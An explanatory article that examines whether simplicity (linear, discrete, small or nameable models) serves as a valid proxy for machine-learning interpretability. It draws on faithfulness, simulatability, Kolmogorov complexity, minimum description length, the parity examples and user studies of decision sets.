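# Simplicity as a proxy for interpretability: linear, discrete, small and nameable systems

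## What interpretability means and how simplicity came to stand for it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model works or what it will do. Researchers have no agreed way of measuring it. Simplicity seems easier to measure, because anyone can count the variables in an equation or the rules in a list, so researchers often use it as a proxy for interpretability. They build linear or small models, or describe complicated models in a few words, assuming that the simpler version will be easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls it "conventional wisdom" that simpler rule-based models are more interpretable than complex ones, and disputes it. Whether the assumption holds depends on what "understand" and "simple" mean, and both words have several meanings.

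### Models, parameters and networks

A model, in machine learning, is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. Suppose the task is to predict the nightly price of a rented flat, in dollars, from its number of bedrooms *b* and its distance *d* from the city centre in kilometres. One possible model is

price = 40 + 30*b* − 5*d*.

The numbers 40, 30 and −5 are its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the prices in a set of recorded examples. For a three-bedroom flat four kilometres out, this model gives 40 + 90 − 20 = 110.

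A neural network does the same job in stages, called layers. In a very small network, the first layer might compute two intermediate numbers,

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*b* − *d*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 3),

and the second layer might combine them into price = 70 + 25*h*₁ − 10*h*₂. The numbers *h*₁ and *h*₂ are activations. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training is over. For the same flat the activations are 2 and 1, and the price again comes to 110.

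The two models give the same result for this flat but different results for others. In the equation, every bedroom adds 30 dollars, whereas in the network, at four kilometres, a second bedroom adds nothing and a third adds 50 dollars. A reader can find the network's pattern by working through the arithmetic, but not by looking at any single parameter. Large networks have many layers and millions or billions of parameters, so a reader cannot work through their arithmetic by hand.

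### Three ways of making a model understandable

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into three threads. The oldest is building models that are interpretable by design, such as linear equations or decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces this practice to the regression models of Gauss and Legendre at the start of the nineteenth century. Statisticians in that tradition restrict a model's complexity beforehand, which makes it interpretable. Machine learning researchers have mostly chosen a model's complexity by how well it predicts instead.

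Other research tries to explain why an already trained model made a particular decision. In much of this work, researchers treat the model as a closed box. They change the inputs and watch the outputs, or train a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the original's behaviour. LIME, for instance, fits an interpretable model to the original's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained.

Mechanistic interpretability, the most recent of the threads, is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Someone who took the price network apart might propose that *h*₂ stands for distance beyond a three-kilometre ring, though it is harder to say what *h*₁ stands for. They could then alter *h*₂ to see whether the price changes as expected.

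These projects simplify different things. Some make the model itself simple, so that people can understand it directly. Others use a surrogate, or a short description of a network's insides, which simplifies the account of the model but not the model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, point out that the belief that simple models are interpretable easily turns into the belief that a simple explanation makes a complex model interpretable. This second belief depends heavily on its condition that the explanation resemble the model closely enough.

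### Faithfulness

This condition is usually called faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that if the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst outcome.

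Better decisions by users also do not show that an explanation reflects how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random content words in the text when it is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation.

When an explanation is itself a model, researchers often measure its fidelity, the rate at which its predictions match those of the original model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this practice assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This is a strong assumption, since long multiplication and repeated addition give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers but are different procedures.

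Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation and so loses some information. They also argue that when a model's makers call it "inherently interpretable", that claim still has to be checked. In their view, human judges cannot check faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. A simplified account therefore needs two separate tests, one of whether it is faithful to the model and one of whether its readers understand it, and counting its parts does not directly measure either.

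### Simulatability and decomposability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that authors called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. One of the definitions he offered is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. A person can do this for the price equation and, with pencil and paper, for the small network. Lipton concludes that in the strictest sense of transparency, where a person must be able to contemplate the whole model at once, "an interpretable model is a simple model". In this sense, simplicity is part of what "interpretable" means, so nobody needs an experiment to connect the two.

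A model can be large but need little work for any one prediction. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions along every path has 1,023 questions in all, but each prediction uses only ten of them. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. He grants that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, though human capacity is limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

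He also warns that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, the price network, with its two activations, is surely easier to work through in full than the tree with 1,023 questions.

Lipton's other relevant notion is decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning. A node in a medical decision tree might correspond to the description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In the price equation, the parameter 30 means dollars per bedroom. A model can satisfy either notion without the other. As Molnar and colleagues point out, a person can interpret a model's components without grasping the whole model. Conversely, a very short equation is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous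 or heavily engineered quantities that mean nothing to the reader.

Even a readable part of a model can mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The weight is clearly labeled in both versions of the model, which may be about the same size.

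### Why researchers count parts

Muggleton and colleagues recall in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) that Donald Michie, in the 1980s, defined machine learning by two measures of performance, predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what the machine had learned. Accuracy was easy to measure but comprehensibility was not, and later definitions kept only accuracy. Comprehensibility was still hard to measure when interest in interpretability surged around 2015.

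Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the available tests into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, researchers give the explanation to people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and check whether they do it better. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but with a simpler task. Lay participants might see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would alter that output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights, serves as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

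The formal level is attractive because experiments on people take time and money and often need ethical approval, while a computer can count the conditions in a rule list instantly. Once a researcher has chosen the quantity to count, what remains is, as Doshi-Velez and Kim say, squarely an optimisation problem, which machine learning researchers are trained to solve. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal proxies most appropriate after someone has validated them on people, though they also allow them for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They also asked how to compare a model that uses few variables with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples), since the two counts have different units.

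Most of the literature has not met the condition directly. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers that contained keywords about explainability and interpretability, and reported the result in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. The figure shows that human tests are rare, but a paper without one could still rely on a proxy that somebody else had validated.

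In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), Guidotti and colleagues report that a researcher choosing between two rules with similar frequency and accuracy may prefer the shorter one "as it is more interpretable". They also report that researchers typically measure a list of rules by the total number of conditions in it, but think the average number of conditions evaluated per case might be "more honest". Lipton makes the same distinction between total size and work per prediction.

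*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) applies such counts to a rule-learning method called TURS. It discusses interpretability in terms of the reliability of the rules' probabilities and the complexity of the model. To compare complexity, it excludes competing models whose predictive score was more than 0.1 below that of TURS, then counts single conditions. TURS had the fewest conditions on 16 of 31 datasets and the fewest rules on 13. Which model is simplest therefore depends somewhat on what one counts, even within one kind of model, and these counts do not measure whether any reader found the rules easier to follow.

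Researchers still use simplicity as a proxy for interpretability. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed metrics that evaluate explanations without human participants. It found 362 publications that proposed such a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. It describes parsimony, the demand that an explanation be brief, as one of the most common proxies for interpretability, and justifies it by the limits of human mental capacity. The group that measures the size of an explanation drew on 51 publications, more than all but two of the other groups. The review left out papers that only reused a metric, so this count reflects how often researchers have proposed size measures, not how often they use them. Dembinsky and colleagues hold that automatic scores cannot replace human assessment of whether an explanation is accessible or helpful.

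### The heuristics, and three strengths of the conjecture

In practice, the advice to make a system simpler breaks down into several heuristics:

- Linearity: make the output a weighted sum of the inputs.
- Discreteness: replace continuous quantities with a few separate values or with yes-or-no conditions.
- Few parts: keep down the number of variables, rules or active internal units.
- Few interactions: let the effect of one variable depend as little as possible on the values of the others.
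- Nameable parts: build the model or the explanation out of things for which ordinary language has a word.

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed much the same items among the factors that might make explanations easier or harder to use. They asked what form the basic units of an explanation, or "cognitive chunks", take, how many there are and whether they combine linearly. They offered these factors as hypotheses to test by experiment. The heuristics can also conflict, since replacing one smooth curve with yes-or-no conditions may take many conditions. It is not obvious that any formal measure of simplicity covers all the heuristics.

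The conjecture that connects simplicity with interpretability has three versions, and the strongest is that interpretability *is* simplicity. This is a conceptual claim, so one clear counterexample defeats it. Dinu and colleagues observe that many in the field treat simple models as interpretable by tautology, and they mock the circular reasoning that a model is interpretable because it is simple, and simple (to understand) because it is interpretable. If "simple" means "easy to understand", the claim is true but doesn't help anyone build an interpretable model. If it means having few parts, the short equation with meaningless inputs is a counterexample, unless interpretability means only simulatability.

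A weaker version of the claim is that simpler models tend to be easier to understand. A single counterexample does not refute a tendency. To test it, researchers have to measure simplicity and understanding separately on the same models, with real readers, and vary one kind of simplicity while holding the others fixed. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. User studies since then have had mixed results. The tendency might well hold for one heuristic but not another, or for novices but not experts.

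The most modest version of the claim is that simplifying is a useful working rule. Someone can follow the rule without thinking the correlation is strong, as long as simplifying helps often enough to justify the loss of accuracy or faithfulness. Testing this means comparing results, such as whether people who simplified a model caught more of its errors than people who spent the same effort on it in another way. The rule could fail even if the correlation holds among existing models. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure may stop being reliable once people optimise for it. A learning method tuned to produce short rules will do so whether or not people understand those rules better.

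## What makes a description simple

To test whether simpler models are easier to understand, a researcher must first decide which of two models is simpler. This can be unclear, as it is with long multiplication and repeated addition, which always give the same answer. The instructions for repeated addition fit into one sentence: keep adding the first number to a running total, and stop when the number of additions equals the second number. Long multiplication needs a table of single-digit products and rules for carrying and shifting. But to multiply 347 by 286, repeated addition takes 286 additions, while long multiplication takes nine single-digit products and some addition.

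### Function, program, run and explanation

Repeated addition and long multiplication compute the same function, which is the pairing of inputs with outputs. The program, or the text of the instructions, is shorter for repeated addition. The run, or the series of steps someone carries out on a particular input, is shorter for long multiplication. The explanation one person gives another might be no more than "it multiplies". Anyone who calls one of these methods simpler has to say whether they mean the function, the program, the run or the explanation.

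Linguists have run into trouble by not specifying what they are calling simple. In *Simplicity of what?*, Terzian and Corbalán (2020) trace how Noam Chomsky and his followers called both the human capacity for language and their own theories of it simple, often without separating the two, and expected both kinds of simplicity to converge. Terzian and Corbalán argue that each claim needs its own justification. The same applies to neural networks, since a complex network can have a short description.

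In 1951 Chomsky gave an exact criterion for simplicity, which Terzian and Corbalán quote. The shorter grammar is simpler, and if two grammars are equally short, the simpler one has the shorter average derivation of a sentence. A grammar is much like a program and a derivation is like a run of it, so this amounts to ranking programs by length and using the number of steps they take only to break ties. By this standard, repeated addition is simpler than long multiplication, however large the numbers are, because its program is shorter.

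### Few kinds of thing or a short statement

Philosophers also distinguish between what a theory contains and how long it takes to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry uses "parsimony" for postulating few kinds of thing, and "elegance" for having few and concise basic principles. There is typically a trade-off between the two. Postulating Neptune, which nobody could then observe directly, added an object to the solar system but let astronomers explain the disturbed orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. The moves from Ptolemy to Copernicus and from Copernicus to Kepler reduced the number of epicycles (circles that ride on other circles) and free parameters. As the entry's *Notes to Simplicity* point out, these were gains in elegance, because the number of objects in the sky stayed the same.

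Counting kinds also requires deciding what counts as a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new particle made of familiar sub-particles, which may or may not count as a new kind.

Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes a dispute in which each side can claim to have the simpler theory. In some experiments, chimpanzees learned to reach for food in ways that the experimenters could not see. One hypothesis is that chimpanzees form beliefs about what the experimenters see. Sceptics reply that the chimpanzees may only be responding to the experimenters' behaviour. Everyone agrees that chimpanzees can represent behaviour, so this explanation doesn't require a further ability. Defenders of mind reading answer that their single hypothesis covers all the experiments, while the sceptics need a different behavioural explanation for each one.

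### A sign of truth or an aid to understanding

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler theories, other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the epistemic claim that it is rational to believe the simpler theory from the methodological claim that it is rational to adopt it as a working theory. Neither claim is about how easily people understand the theory. Sober grants that people find simple theories easy to understand, but denies that this shows why simplicity should bear on truth. He had made a similar point in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)* (1998), where he called the practical appeal of simple theories "transparent" and their connection with truth the puzzle.

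In machine learning, the best-developed arguments for simplicity concern prediction. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the example of fitting a curve to *n* data points. Some polynomial of degree *n* − 1 passes through all of them, but it fits the random errors in the data as well as the pattern, and usually predicts new points from the same source badly. To avoid this overfitting, statisticians subtract a penalty from a model's score for each adjustable parameter, though they disagree about how large the penalty should be. By the formulas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Bayesian information criterion penalises each parameter about three and a half times as heavily as the Akaike information criterion when there are 1,000 data points. One proposed reconciliation is that the Bayesian criterion is meant for finding models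 that are probably true, and Akaike's for finding models that predict accurately. Neither formula measures whether a person can follow the model.

Even the link between simplicity and truth is disputed. Harold Jeffreys held that simpler laws are more probable before any evidence comes in, so a straight line is more probable than a parabola. Karl Popper objected that every straight line is also a parabola, one whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". Jeffreys's defenders can reply that curves with a zero squared term don't count as parabolas, but this changes which families of curves they are comparing.

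Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that rule-learning programs need to prefer short rules to avoid overfitting. They deny that this makes short rules more interpretable, if interpretability means more than being easy to read. One of their examples is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply it, but it conflicts with what people know about the weather. An argument that short rules predict well therefore does not support the claim that people understand them better, and a rule that people understand immediately may be false.

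### Green and grue

The length of a statement depends on the vocabulary used to write it. The traditional example is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. They are also equally short, but the first implies that emeralds first examined from then on will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

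The length of a definition can't by itself show which of two vocabularies is simpler, because it depends on which words are taken as basic. Suppose "grue" describes things that are green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise, and "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date.

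This dependence on language is a serious problem for anyone who takes shortness as a sign of truth, because the facts about emeralds do not depend on English. It is less serious for interpretability. Explanations are for readers who already have a vocabulary, so there is a reason to measure length in their words. The drawback is that the same description can be simple for a chemist and complicated for a judge.

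### Kolmogorov complexity

Information theory partly removes the dependence on language by measuring an object by the shortest computer program that produces it. If the object is written as a string of bits, *x*, its Kolmogorov complexity in a chosen general-purpose programming language, *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this idea independently in the 1960s.

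Grünwald gives examples using sequences of 10,000 bits. One consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a program of fewer than fifty characters prints it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the sequence. Most strings also have no program much shorter than themselves. Bédard (2025) proves this in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* by counting the short programs, which are too few to produce most strings. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

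The definition mentions a language, so the dependence has not gone away yet. The invariance theorem limits it. For any two general-purpose languages, 1 and 2, there is a constant *c* such that for every string *x*,

|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This holds because we can write an interpreter in language 1 that runs programs written in language 2. Putting it in front of the shortest language 2 program for *x* gives a language 1 program for *x* that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, plus a little punctuation to mark where the interpreter ends. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the larger of the two overheads, so it doesn't depend on *x*. For a string of a billion bits, an interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters.

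The choice of description language can matter more than anything else when a string is short. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make any chosen long string simple by adding a single exception to an ordinary language, so that a very short program prints that string. The new language is still general-purpose, and the invariance theorem still holds. *LT^2C^2* (2013) concludes that for any given sequence there is some machine on which its complexity is minimal, and calls the dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences. The theorem also sets no upper limit on the constant that bounds the difference between two languages, which in practice can be arbitrarily large, according to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012).

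*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) quotes a 1965 passage in which Kolmogorov supposed that "reasonable" languages would give estimates of complexity that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes well defined. A difference of hundreds of bits is small for a novel, but the rules and explanations that people hope to understand are far shorter. A condition on one of ten yes-or-no inputs takes about 4.3 bits to write down, because there are 20 possible conditions (ten inputs with two values each). A list of twenty such conditions takes fewer than 90 bits, so an uncertainty of hundreds of bits is larger than the whole list.

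A further difficulty is that no program can compute *K*(*x*) for every *x*. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose such a program existed, and that it took 1,000 bits together with the code to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a given number. Setting that number to 2,000 bits adds only about twenty bits. The result is a program of roughly 1,020 bits that prints a string which, by assumption, has no program shorter than 2,000 bits. Any program that prints *x* still gives an upper bound on *K*(*x*), but simplicity in its most general form lacks the ease of measurement that made it attractive as a proxy.

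### Paying for the model and for the data

Practical methods give up the general-purpose language. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses a more limited way of describing things, for which a computer can find the shortest description. In its oldest and simplest form it selects the model *M* that minimises

L(*M*) + L(*D*|*M*),

where L(*M*) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(*D*|*M*) is the number of bits needed to state the data *D* with the model's help. If the model assigns a probability to the data, L(*D*|*M*) is the negative logarithm of that probability, to base 2. Improbable data take more bits.

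Suppose the data are 10,000 bits and exactly a fifth of them are ones, in no apparent order. A model that treats each bit as the toss of a fair coin takes almost no bits to state, but the data then take 10,000 bits to write out. A model that gives each bit a 20 per cent chance of being a one takes about 7 more bits to state, because it has to specify which whole percentage to use, but the data then take only about 7,219 bits. A model that contains the entire sequence takes 10,000 bits to state and leaves no data to write out. The total is lowest for the 20 per cent model, so the formula guards against overfitting. One could score an explanation of a neural network in the same way, with the explanation as *M* and the network's behaviour as *D*.

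The grue problem recurs in the first term, L(*M*). Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very large L(*M*) under one code and a quite small one under another, so the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Early work tried to choose the code that did best in the worst case over all possible data, but this was not always feasible. Later versions of the principle replace the two-part formula with more refined ones. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) present the refined principle as an extension of both Bayesian statistics and methods that penalise complexity. Its purpose is still to draw good inferences from data.

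### The parity of ten bits

The choice of language can matter a lot, even when describing a small function. The parity of ten switches, each on (1) or off (0), is 1 if an odd number are on and 0 if an even number are. In English, the whole function is "is the number of ones odd?"

Parity can also be written as an OR of ANDs, the usual form for a set of rules. Each term is a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off", and the output is 1 if all the conditions in at least one term hold. If a term left out switch 7, flipping that switch would change the parity but not whether the term holds, so the term would give the wrong answer for one of the two positions. Every term therefore has to include all ten switches and covers exactly one setting of them. Of the 1,024 possible settings, 512 have an odd number of ones, so the rule set needs 512 terms of ten conditions each,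 or 5,120 conditions in total.

A decision tree does no better, because every path has to test every switch, which gives 1,024 leaves. But if branches can rejoin, 19 tests are enough. After each switch, all that matters is whether the count so far is odd or even, so the diagram has one test for the first switch and two for each of the other nine.

An XOR gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Nine XOR gates in a row compute the parity of ten bits. An engineer who has only AND, OR and NOT gates can build each XOR from four of them, for a total of 36 gates. As with Neptune, allowing one more kind of thing makes the description shorter.

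| How one writes parity | Size for 10 bits | Size for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| OR of ANDs | 512 terms of 10 conditions | 524,288 terms of 20 conditions |
| Decision tree | 1,024 leaves | 1,048,576 leaves |
| Tree whose branches may rejoin | 19 tests | 39 tests |
| Circuit of XOR gates | 9 gates | 19 gates |
| English | a few words | the same few words |

The invariance theorem doesn't apply here because it compares general-purpose languages. Rule sets and decision trees are not general-purpose because they can't repeat a step or keep a count. Each additional switch doubles the size of the tree but adds only one gate to the circuit, so no constant limits the gap between them.

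Whether parity is linear also depends on the arithmetic. In the field with two elements, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so parity is the linear function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀. With ordinary real numbers, it is about as far from linear as a function can be. Whatever the position of any one switch, exactly half of the settings of the others make the total odd, so no single switch gives any information about the answer. The best linear fit, by least squares over all 1,024 settings, gives every switch a weight of zero and always outputs 0.5. An exact formula has to multiply inputs together. For two switches it is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, and for ten it has 1,023 terms, one for each possible group of switches. But if one writes "off" as 1 and "on" as −1, and the answer likewise, parity needs only one term, the product of the ten inputs.

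The choice of language also affects what a learning method can find. Suppose the data are the complete parity table for ten switches, which takes 1,024 bits, and the models are decision trees, encoded with at least one bit per leaf. The full tree takes more than 1,024 bits, so it saves nothing over copying out the table. Smaller trees do not help either, because any path that leaves out a switch ends at a leaf where half the settings are odd. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is therefore a tree with a single leaf that gives both answers equal probability. By this measure, parity has no pattern when the language is decision trees. Grünwald accepts that in a limited language some regular sequences will always look irregular.

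A person given the 512 terms could check any setting of the switches against them, yet might well never notice that the terms are about odd numbers. The English sentence works well because its readers can already count and know what "odd" means.

### Short programs with long runs

A description can be short in the reader's own language and still leave the reader unable to follow what happens. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, an essay published online, describes a hypothetical program that plays chess perfectly by brute force. The program lists every legal sequence of moves until each one ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backwards and marks each position with the best result the player to move can force. Once it has marked the opening position, it plays whichever move leads to the best mark. In principle, this method determines whether one player can force a win or both can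 force at least a draw in any finite game where two players take turns and nothing is hidden.

The paragraph above is nearly the whole program. No computer could run it on chess, since there are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 sequences of three, and the number keeps growing exponentially. Even if one could, a grandmaster who had read and understood every line of the program would have no idea why it had just moved a rook. The program chose that move by comparing an astronomical number of continuations, too many for anyone to go through. The essay concludes that an opponent is really facing a giant look-up table of positions and moves, and that interpreting the program would mean fitting the whole table into one's head.

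One comment on the essay points out that this table, though huge, has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program generates it. This holds if the program chooses among equally good moves by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. If it chooses at random, the table's description has to include every random choice. Another comment replies that the essay's point was that low Kolmogorov complexity does not automatically bring interpretability.

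The essay's conclusion about the look-up table is too strong as a general rule. The same program could play a much smaller game, in which two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game can go only 274 ways, and the program will begin by taking two. A person can explain this move without going through the tree, by the rule that a player should always leave the opponent a multiple of four. The rule is a simple and correct description of the function, but it is unfaithful to the program, which contains no rule about multiples of four and never divides. Nobody has found a comparably short rule for perfect chess.

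One could try to repair the measure by counting running time as well as program length. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, due to Leonid Levin, that adds the logarithm of the computing time to the length of the program. For the present purpose, the logarithm gives running time far too little weight. A run of 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, a number with 121 digits, adds only 400 bits, about as much as fifty typed characters. Chomsky's 1951 criterion, applied to programs, would give running time even less weight, since it would count only between programs of equal length. Someone who wants to know whether a person can follow a single move would have to use the number of steps, not its logarithm.

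### What has to be fixed before "simpler" is true or false

Which of two functions is simpler can depend on how they are described. One example is parity of ten switches and "at least nine", a function that outputs 1 if at least nine of the ten switches are on. As a rule set, "at least nine" is much simpler. It needs ten terms of nine conditions, each leaving out a different switch, for a total of 90 conditions, while parity needs 5,120. But parity is the simpler circuit if any kind of two-input gate is allowed, because it takes nine gates and "at least nine" takes more.

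The reason is that nine gates can connect ten switches only if each switch, and each gate's output, goes to a single place. If seven of the switches are fixed at "on", the circuit must compute whether at least two of the remaining three are on, using at most two working gates. The first gate has to combine two of these switches into one bit before the third is used. But the answer depends on whether none, one or both of those two are on, and one bit can't distinguish three cases.

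Anyone can check a claim about simplicity once the speaker has specified a language, an object and a resource to count. "Parity is simpler than at least nine" is false of rule sets but true of circuits, so it is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies the language. The object matters because a short program may take many steps to run, and a simple account of its moves may not describe the program at all. The resource could be bits of text, conditions, gates or the steps in a single prediction.

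Margot and Luta (2020) make these choices explicitly in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*. Their object is the set of rules an algorithm has learned, their language is if-then rules, and their resource is the total number of conditions across all the rules. Each algorithm's score is the smallest total among the algorithms compared, divided by its own total. The most compact algorithm therefore scores 1, and one with twice as many conditions scores 0.5. Their overall interpretability score is a weighted sum of this score and separate scores for accuracy and stability. They note that the overall score is meaningful only within the set of algorithms compared and for the given setting.

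Within those limits, the simplicity score is well defined. Margot and Luta also claim that a high score ensures that people can easily understand the model, but counting conditions can't establish that. An algorithm can score 1 with thousands of conditions if its competitors have even more. Margot and Luta write that scoring a single algorithm on its own would require a threshold, which they suggest setting by asking people in a survey how large a rule set they would be willing to use.

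## Do people understand simpler models better?

People can be willing to use a set of rules without understanding it. The usual argument that smaller models are easier to understand is based on working memory, which keeps information available while someone is using it but has room for only a few items. To understand a model, a person has to hold some representation of it in mind and work with it. A simpler model uses less working memory, so people should understand it better.

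Researchers have tested several thousand people to see whether they understand simpler models better. The results depend on whether the researchers asked people to apply a model, predict its output, catch its mistakes or say how convincing they found it.

### Holding a model in mind

Philosophers use "grasping" for what a person does with a representation they understand. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, equates a model's interpretability with the degree to which people understand it, and asks what it takes to grasp the function the model computes. He wants signs of grasping that one person could check in another, since a feeling of understanding is not enough. He draws on Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who hold that people grasp a representation to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it or use it to work out what would happen if something were different. He also draws on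 de Regt and Dieks, who hold that people grasp a representation to the extent that they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating.

The linear price equation meets this last test, because anyone who looks at it can see that an extra bedroom always raises the price. A reader could carry out every multiplication in the small price network correctly and still be surprised that an extra bedroom sometimes adds nothing to the price. Simulatability, the ability to step through a model to its output, is therefore a weaker requirement than de Regt and Dieks's. A reader who has noticed that bedrooms affect the price only when 2*b* is greater than *d* can meet both requirements.

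Räz treats understanding as a matter of degree. He thinks it natural to say that a model becomes less interpretable as it gains inputs, and accepts that above some threshold people may stop understanding it entirely. This is consistent with the memory argument.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) recounts the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that working memory can hold about seven items, but that an item can itself be complex. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember as nine separate items, but a reader who knows the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA can remember them as three. How much of a person's memory a model takes up therefore depends on what that person already knows.

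The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a simpler model leaves less to hold in mind. Working memory limits how much a person can hold at one time, but counts of rules or variables measure a total. Someone who multiplies 347 by 286 through repeated addition only has to remember the running total and the number of additions so far at any point. Long multiplication takes far fewer steps, but there is more to remember without paper. Similarly, a person checking a long list of independent rules can forget each rule once they see it does not apply. A larger model usually takes longer to work through and creates more chances for mistakes, but it does not necessarily require a person to remember more at once.

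### Applying a model by hand

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow people down when they apply decision sets (collections of independent if-then rules). The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A participant might learn that an alien was laughing and that it was the weekend, then use the rules to choose a meal that would satisfy the alien. In a second version, the aliens had symptoms and the rules recommended drugs.

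Lage and colleagues varied the size of the decision set from two to ten lines and the length of each recommendation from two to five terms. In separate experiments, they introduced one, three or five new concepts, each standing for a combination of conditions, or varied how often the alien's own conditions appeared in the rules. Participants had to find a recommendation, check a suggested one, or decide whether its correctness would change if one observation about the alien were different. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They analysed the answers of 367, and most of those they excluded had failed the practice questions.

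Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer. Each extra line added about one second, and each extra term in a recommendation about two. Going from one concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, compared with eight or nine for going from two lines to ten. Repeating the alien's conditions had no clear effect. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect of size was statistically significant in only one of the two versions, and the paper's text and its table of results are inconsistent about which one.

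None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest that this is because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so any effect would have appeared in response times instead. People took longer to use the larger rule sets, but if understanding means being able to use the rules correctly, the experiments did not show that people understood them less.

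Participants found questions about what would change, the kind central to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, harder than finding a recommendation. They took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, depending on the experiment, and got more of them wrong. But the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in all three tasks. This gives some reason to think that a simulation test can indicate which rule sets will be harder to use for other tasks, at least when those tasks also consist of working through the rules.

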